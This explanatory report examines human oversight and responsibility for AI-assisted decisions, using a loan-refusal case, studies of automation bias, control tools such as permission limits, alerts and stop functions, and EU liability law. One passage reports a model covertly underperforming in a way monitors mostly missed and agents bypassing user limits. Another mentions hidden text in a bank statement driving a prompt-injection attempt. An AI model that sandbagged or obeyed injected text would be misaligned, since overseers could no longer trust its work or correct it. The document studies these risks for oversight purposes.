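- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons.
- **Tracing:** the behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

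The bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant probably can't repay it. This applicant's freelance income is directly relevant to whether she can repay, but the tool would have recommended the same refusal if she had earned nothing from freelancing, so it failed the tracking condition. An investigator can test for this failure by changing facts that should matter, such as the size of a payment, and facts that shouldn't, such as its label, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

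Suppose an engineer at the software company knew that summaries sometimes dropped freelance income but had no say in how the bank used them. The officer could change the decision but didn't know about the fault. Neither had both the knowledge and the influence, so the tracing condition fails even though a person confirmed the refusal.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three human roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. The last role might have helped freelancers most, because a manager who compared refusal rates by occupation each month could notice a pattern that an officer reading one plausible summary at a time might miss.

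The theory does not specify whose reasons are relevant. If the bank preferred to avoid freelancers because their files take longer to check, a tool that refused them for that reason would track the bank's wishes perfectly. The law has to settle which reasons the bank may act on.

### Do people catch a system's errors?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with a task much like the loan officer's, in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. The other four groups could also explore explanations, including Shapley values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard or a chatbot.

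| Explanations | Final answer agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 67% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot that discussed the user's own criteria | 85% | 64% | 26% |
| Chatbot run by a language model | 89% | 63% | 11% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. They also helped people correct some of their own mistakes. People with the basic scripted chatbot switched to the AI's answer in 60 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, compared with 35 per cent for people without explanations. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Every group would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers.

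He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do. The group with the language model spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for people without explanations. Yet it was the worst of the four groups with explanations at identifying which facts most influenced the AI. A common suggestion for reducing over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Everyone in this experiment did so, which suggests the precaution isn't enough by itself.

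Professional experience only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In practice, a hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but people may also be less alert to them.

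Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. Some of that gap could be the benefit of good advice, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

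The effort required also affects how well people check a system's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. For the loan officer, even clicking to open the statements is extra work, and reading them takes much more.

Supervising a team of AI agents may be harder still. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several specialised agents on three experiments, and caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the specialised agents' recorded errors. Some of the errors the person caught were subtle. In one case, the person noticed that measurements stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm, and an agent then corrected the code. The agents caught many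 of the other errors themselves, but the results suggest that a bank shouldn't count on one supervisor to find most of its agents' errors.

### When people overrule too much

People don't always defer to machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Several studies it covers found that people often overrode recommendations. Some overrides may reflect racial bias, and others may be based on facts the algorithm lacks. In one study, the judges who outperformed the algorithm seemed to draw on details in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances.

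A bank therefore has to count the errors its officers add as well as those they remove. If the tool is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, officers catch a share $c$ of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share $w$ of its correct recommendations, the error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,w$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officers catch 40 per cent of them, leaving 30 errors. If they also overturn 4 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, they add 38 new errors, for a total of 68. Review has made the decisions less accurate, although the bank might still prefer it if the errors removed do more harm than those added. Officers who have the full statements are much better placed to improve on the tool than those who see only its summary.

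### Five tools for control

| Tool | Use at the bank | What it requires of a person | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The tool can recommend a refusal but can't send one | Decide in advance what the tool may do | Attempts to exceed the limits fail, including through another component |
| Approval | An officer decides before the refusal takes effect | Examine the file and be willing to disagree | Shares of planted errors caught and of correct recommendations wrongly overturned |
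| Alerts | The screen flags a doubtful summary | Notice the alert and investigate | Share of real errors flagged, number of false alarms, decisions with and without the alert |
| Stop function | The bank halts all use of the tool | Recognise a serious problem and accept the cost of stopping | Time from the order to the last output, in unannounced drills |
| Return to an earlier version | The bank goes back to the previous summariser | Choose a sound version and find the people already affected | The old version reproduces its logged outputs; the bank reopens the affected cases |

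**Permission limits** demand the least attention while the system is running. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes limits that shrink each time one party delegates to another. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the sets of permissions held along the chain, the last agent may do only what all of them allow:

$$A = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

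Suppose an officer may read files, recommend decisions and approve loans, while the credit tool may only read and recommend, and the summariser may only read. Hidden text in a bank statement might cause the summariser to try to approve a loan, but the attempt would fail. Tallam's design can also take earlier actions into account, for example by blocking outside messages once an agent has read confidential files. It can allow, deny, pause, change, postpone or undo an action, refer it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions. The core software applied the successively narrower limits correctly in every trial, but Tallam, who works for an AI company, had not yet tested the full design on live agents. Such limits wouldn't have helped the applicant, because the summariser acted within its permissions.

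**Approval** is the safeguard that the experiments above put in doubt. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. This would provide the real test of oversight that Buscemi and colleagues' scheme lacks. The planted errors should be about as rare as errors in practice. If one file in 50 has an error, a test with 100 errors needs 5,000 files. Spreading these over months of ordinary work is easier than running them in a week, as long as someone removes the planted errors before they reach a customer.

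For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Two people who each independently catch 40 per cent of errors together catch 64 per cent, but if both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors, and then the second person adds almost nothing.

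**Alerts** direct attention to the cases that need it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a lender who sees a yellow flag when a model is unsure. The lender may still accept a wrong refusal, or may overturn an uncertain but correct approval, perhaps because of prejudice, and leave the applicant worse off than if the model had decided alone.

Uncertainty can still be a useful signal. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers sent people the 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On those it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So after an alert, an officer probably needs the original statements more than further help from the same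 tool.

A warning from other models may work better. A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

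The summariser might omit income without showing any uncertainty. An alert that compares each summary with the applicant's bank statements could catch this. In this case, the statements showed 2,900 euros a month coming in, and the summary reported 1,450. But refunds and transfers would cause false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries omit income, and the alert flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 sound ones. Fewer than one in six alerts would then indicate a real omission, and officers may learn to dismiss them, as the Therac-25 operator did with error messages.

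Alerts can also pause the work. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running agents that pauses the session when it detects signs of an agent bypassing the user's limits, then lets the user decide whether to continue. But monitors can miss some kinds of behavior. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly underperforming, meaning that it did worse work than it was capable of and did not disclose this.

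### Stopping within 35 seconds

The same month, OpenAI made an unusually measurable claim about a **stop function** in *Control Room*, which describes a central system that tracks the company's research models at work and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, the system marks the job as ended, and the job's next request to run the model fails. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 seconds is the maximum, and the delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, but the company's public products have separate arrangements.

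The claim specifies a starting point, an end point and a maximum, so an auditor could test it with unannounced drills, including some in which the central system fails. But the clock starts only after the decision to stop the job. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports another rule, from August 2026, under which OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff used all 30 minutes, the model could run for about 50 times the 35 seconds claimed, plus the time taken to raise the alert. Monitors can pause risky jobs directly, which should make many stops faster. A full test would therefore measure the time from the start of the harmful behaviour.

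Stopping the system also has to be safe. An insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, could harm a patient by switching off. A bank can stop a credit tool more easily, but it needs enough staff to process the waiting applications by hand. Otherwise managers will hesitate to stop the tool.

**Returning to an earlier version** helps when a recent change caused the problem, but not when the earlier version has the same fault. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days. The bank could do the same with the summariser only if the model company still offered the previous version, and it would also have to restore the old instructions and settings. A rollback does nothing for people the bank has already refused, so someone must use the logs to find them and decide their cases again.

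### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little power to prevent it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to the controls absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

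One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand.

The loan officer is in a similar position. The officer confirmed the refusal and has the highest causal score of anyone involved, so the bank could easily blame the case on one employee's carelessness. The bank's own records can show whether that is fair. Suppose each officer has to decide 160 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves three minutes per case. If checking the statements properly takes five minutes per case, an officer can properly check at most 96 cases, and the bank has in effect decided that at least 64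 will not be properly checked.

Investigators should also ask whether officers received the warning about freelancers, how often they overruled the tool, and what happened to those who did. An override rate near zero is ambiguous because the tool may be accurate, but a reprimand for slow work is strong evidence that the officer had no authority in practice. The idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse an officer who had ten minutes per file, a clear warning and a working override button but still confirmed the refusal after 18 seconds.

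## Does better evidence settle who is responsible?

Suppose an investigator has complete logs of the refused loan, has rerun the summariser, and knows how long the officer had for each file. The investigator can say what happened and what would have changed the result. Some philosophers think there could still be nobody it would be fair to blame.

### The case for doubt

Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, accept that explanations can help engineers improve a model and give customers some account of a decision. But they argue that an explanation doesn't identify the person who should answer for the decision. Human brains are opaque too, yet when a judge makes a biased decision, everyone knows who made it. With a learned model, they see an obstacle at each of five steps:

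1. **Finding the error.** People can't check the huge number of automated decisions, so many errors go unnoticed.
2. **Finding its source.** The fault may lie in the model or its data, and the model's owner can refuse outsiders access.
3. **Showing that someone could have predicted it.** Developers don't directly control what a model learns, so they often can't foresee its mistakes.
4. **Choosing among the people involved.** Many teams contribute. Developers may know little about lending, and lenders may know little about machine learning.
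5. **Making the responsible person bear the consequences.** The legal and professional mechanisms for this are underdeveloped.

Berber and Srećković then ask who could be responsible even in principle. Holding people responsible seems unfair if they had no control over the decision. A machine has no consciousness or intentions, and blaming it would give the people around it an excuse. Sharing responsibility between people and machines requires a way to divide it, which nobody has. Without one, whoever works with the machine may get all the blame, or everyone may blame the machine. They also reject treating the harm like storm damage, for which nobody is responsible. They end by asking whether society should use these models for high-stakes decisions at all.

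### How well do the steps hold up?

A random check can partly overcome the first obstacle. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, reopens 400 of those files at random and finds 20 wrong refusals. That is 5 per cent, so about 480 of the 9,600 unopened files are probably wrong. The bank now knows roughly how large the problem is, but it can't identify those 480 people.

Logs and reruns can often locate the source of an error, as they did with the word "regular" in the summariser's instructions. Secrecy can prevent this, but Berber and Srećković themselves say that secrecy isn't inherent in machine learning, and a court can order a company to disclose its records.

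The third step is the weakest, because the software company could still measure how often summaries omit income. Berber and Srećković also concede in a footnote that their doubts don't extend to negligence, such as failing to check a system for bias or continuing to use it after finding some. Their doubts therefore don't apply to a software company that never tried its tool on freelancers. The argument applies mainly to careful developers whose tests missed something, and somebody still has to decide how much testing counts as careful.

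They also attribute some of the unpredictability to randomness. But randomness in training doesn't make a finished scoring model unpredictable, and a developer can measure how often a language model leaves something out even if its wording varies.

The fourth step describes a practical difficulty that documentation and contracts can reduce. The fifth step has become less convincing since 2023 because the AI Act now assigns duties to each company, although most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

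### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in control

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) distinguishes control from knowledge, the two conditions for responsibility that learned models make harder to meet.

Evidence can fill gaps in knowledge by showing what a developer knew and what a reasonable test would have revealed. It also changes who is to blame for later failures. The first freelancer denied a loan because of an unforeseeable fault in a lending tool may have nobody to blame. But once the software company has a report of that fault, it can't plead ignorance when the same fault affects another freelancer.

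Evidence can't give people control they didn't have when the system acted. One of Coeckelbergh's examples is an automated defence system that reacts to missiles faster than any person could. A perfect log might show why it fired at the wrong target, but nobody would have had time to stop it. Avoiding this problem requires a different design or a decision not to use the system. The bank has easier options, such as delaying each refusal by a day or giving officers enough time to read the statements.

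The people who set up such a system did control that choice, and so does a manager who gives officers too little time to check.

### Is there a gap at all?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Berber and Srećković cite, holds that people are always responsible for a machine's actions because they determine its goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. On this view, the software company is responsible for what its tool learned because it chose how the tool would learn.

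The dispute is about whether controlling a process gives someone enough control over each result to be responsible for it. It seems to do so when the developer knows the failure rate. A company that sells 1,000 brakes knowing that ten will fail can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ten. But if no reasonable test would have revealed a fault, Bryson's view makes it hard to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. One way to keep that distinction is to separate blame from the duty to put things right.

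### Responsibility without blame

Goetze (2022) takes this approach in *Mind the Gap*. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would be failing to understand something about being a parent.

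Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is finished. Even if they aren't to blame, they therefore owe the people their systems harm something such as an apology, compensation, an explanation or a repair. In the loan case, the software company's engineers should correct the instruction and help find other freelancers whom the bank wrongly refused.

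Clear evidence that engineers did everything right doesn't remove their reasons to respond, so entanglement doesn't depend only on uncertainty about fault. Goetze discusses a careful lorry driver who kills a child who runs into the road. Everyone can see that the driver did nothing wrong, yet most people would be troubled if the driver felt no special connection to the death.

This is a plausible account of what decent developers do after a failure, but it doesn't settle how much each party owes. The model company, the software company and the bank all shaped the refusal, so all three are entangled with it. Goetze says that stronger entanglements create obligations while weaker ones only create reasons to act, but a court couldn't calculate compensation from their strength, which Goetze ties to how central the connection is to a person's identity.

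### Duties before the harm

The philosopher Fabio Tollon focuses on developers' moral obligations while they build a system, rather than on blame after it fails. He argues that developers keep these obligations even when a system continues to learn and may reach its goals in ways they can't control. In his view, developers who can't foresee all the consequences must still assess the risks and consider what the system will mean to the society that uses it. For a credit tool, that could include asking how people are affected by being judged on a summary they never see.

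This doesn't establish who is to blame for the applicant's refusal, but settling the duties in advance gives an investigator something to compare people's conduct with. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company that follows the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder for the company to claim, if a model later causes a disaster, that nobody was responsible for the risk.

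### Can the law manage without technical proof?

Legislators can decide who pays without deciding who is to blame. Their main options differ in what the injured person has to prove.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fault | Harm, a breached duty and a causal link | The party at fault |
| Strict liability for products | Harm, a defect and a causal link | The manufacturer, however careful it was |
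| No-fault compensation | Harm and that the system caused it | An institution or fund named in advance |

Strict liability is much older than computers. In some legal systems, for example, a farmer must pay for damage done by escaped cattle even after taking every precaution. Goetze accepts that such a rule may be good policy but says that it "solves the wrong problem", because it leaves open how to judge the farmer morally. The objection is fair against strict liability as a theory of blame, but an injured person may care more about compensation than blame.

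Berber and Srećković consider a no-fault system in which the institution that sells or uses the model pays. They see its practical advantages, but worry that profitable companies would treat compensation as a minor cost. If each of the bank's roughly 500 wrong refusals a year cost the applicant 1,000 euros, and everyone claimed, the bank would pay 500,000 euros. If only one in ten applicants discovered the error, it would pay 50,000. A tool that saves the bank 300,000 euros a year would be profitable only in the second case. No-fault compensation still depends on evidence, because people can't claim for errors they never discover.

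They also consider asking people to consent to automated decisions after explaining the risks, as doctors do before surgery. They reject this because it could become an excuse for negligence. Consent would also mean little to an applicant who needs a loan and has nowhere else to apply.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

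The directive wouldn't help the loan applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data, but not the cost of a refused loan. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, whose sellers will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR, which allows compensation if the bank infringed it and she suffered damage as a result.

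Suppose instead that a hospital buys software that uses the same language model to summarise patients' records. A summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is seriously injured. The patient can claim from the software's manufacturer without proving that it was careless. If a defect in the language model made the software defective, the model company is liable too, and the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The companies then settle between themselves how much each pays.

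The doctor's failure to check the original record doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the patient. For injuries like this one, the directive also bars manufacturers from excluding liability in their terms of service, which removes much of the protection software firms have sought through disclaimers. Companies that have the records and the experts, rather than the patient, must then answer the hardest questions of attribution.

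The patient must still prove a defect, the injury and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence. It does the same if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use.
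- **Presumed causation.** If the patient has established a defect, and the injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whatever was too difficult to prove.

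The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. The standard is objective, so a company can't use this defence merely because it never ran the relevant test. But if the defence succeeds, the patient bears the loss, which leaves something like the philosophers' gap in the law. The directive allows states to fund compensation for such cases but doesn't require it.

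### Why a company might want a good log

Suppose 100 patients each claim 50,000 euros from the software company. The software caused 60 of the injuries, and something else caused the other 40. Suppose also that a good log would be enough to decide every case correctly, and that without one neither side could prove anything. The table shows what the company would pay in total.

| Rule | Without a log | With a log |
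|---|---|---|
| Patients must prove everything | 0 | 3 million euros |
| The court presumes defect and causation | 5 million euros | 3 million euros |

Under the first rule, keeping a log costs the company 3 million euros, so it has a reason not to keep one. Under the second, keeping a log saves the company 2 million euros, because it can use the log to defeat the 40 unfounded claims. In practice, the effect will be smaller, because courts won't apply a presumption in every case and logs won't settle every dispute.

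The incentive is also incomplete, because the company only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log it never kept. The patient would then probably have to rely on the rule for technical complexity, or argue that failing to keep the log broke a mandatory safety requirement. How courts treat missing records may therefore affect companies' behaviour as much as how they treat existing ones.

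In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to find out where they keep their design, testing and update records and how quickly they could collect and explain them. A court can demand evidence in an understandable form, so handing over raw logs may not be enough.

### How many countries are ready?

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In about August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number that have finished has probably risen since.

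Austria is almost certain to be late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had closed on 12 November and that the government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament. A directive binds states, so an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

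The rules will differ even among states that implement the directive on time. Finland will still deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finnish and Swedish drafts also require less than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions to apply, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

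### How developers see their own part

Legal duties work better if the people who build a system accept them. For *Not in my AI* (2022), Nichol, Halley and colleagues interviewed 40 people at 15 organisations who developed predictive models for American health care, between July 2019 and July 2020. They found eight ways in which some interviewees distanced themselves from possible harm.

| Playing down the risk | Playing down the developer's part |
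|---|---|
| Health care is no different from other fields | The clinician makes the final decision |
| Medicine without machine learning is worse | The problem is how people use the product |
| The benefits justify the risks | This isn't my job or my expertise |
| The risks concern other kinds of AI | Regulation prevents the harm |

One developer compared a model to a cartoon dog that points at something, leaving the clinician to look and decide. The software company could likewise say that the loan officer makes the decision. But an officer with too little time to check may be relying on the company to have tested the tool, in which case each expects the other to catch errors.

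Other developers accepted some responsibility. One said that a data scientist has "tremendous powers" because clients don't understand how a model's threshold affects its errors. This developer preferred to set the threshold so that an insurer would pay more claims. Another had steered colleagues away from building models that predicted costs. But few described taking such action, and some doubted that they could prevent misuse by a client or their own employer. Almost nobody made both kinds of statement. A later analysis of the same interviews found some moral engagement in 70 per cent of participants, but most of them were only aware of a moral issue.

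*Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the developers generally showed little knowledge of the laws that applied to their products, so trust in regulation is a poor reason to stop worrying. The interviews predate today's language models, and they don't show how common these attitudes are because the sample was small and came mostly from private companies.

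Developers' attitudes may be open to change. *Machine learning for precision medicine*, a follow-up study of group exercises, reports that developers first discussed patients mainly as sources of data, but began to speak in the first person when asked to imagine being patients. The study doesn't show whether they later built different models.

### Whom do the records protect?

A company can document its tests, pass its audits and keep perfect logs while the people it harms get nothing. The company decides most of what it records and employs people who can interpret the results. In a dispute, it can produce the log entry showing that an officer confirmed the refusal. The AI Act allows authorities to fine the company but doesn't give the applicant a right to compensation.

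The same thing can happen outside AI. EU law requires large companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, explains that a 2026 revision no longer requires member states to let victims sue over breaches. Companies must still do the checks, but victims may have no claim when a company does the checks badly. Rühl urges states to allow such claims anyway.

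Williams, Cloete and colleagues argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that transparency and explanation achieve little unless someone can call the company to account. This is a reason to give people rights to use the records, not to keep fewer records. Without a log, the injured patient might be unable to show that the summary omitted the allergy, and the company's best defence would be that nobody knows what happened. Coeckelbergh notes that the parties to a failure may have an interest in misrepresenting their own part. Records that those parties can't secretly change are therefore most valuable to the people least able to investigate.

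The bank's sample of 400 files shows what such rights would need to cover. The 20 people whose files the bank reopened can get a new decision, but the other 480 or so don't know that anything went wrong, so a right to complain is of little use to them. The bank has their applications and logs, so it could rerun every refusal with a corrected summariser and write to the people whose result changes.
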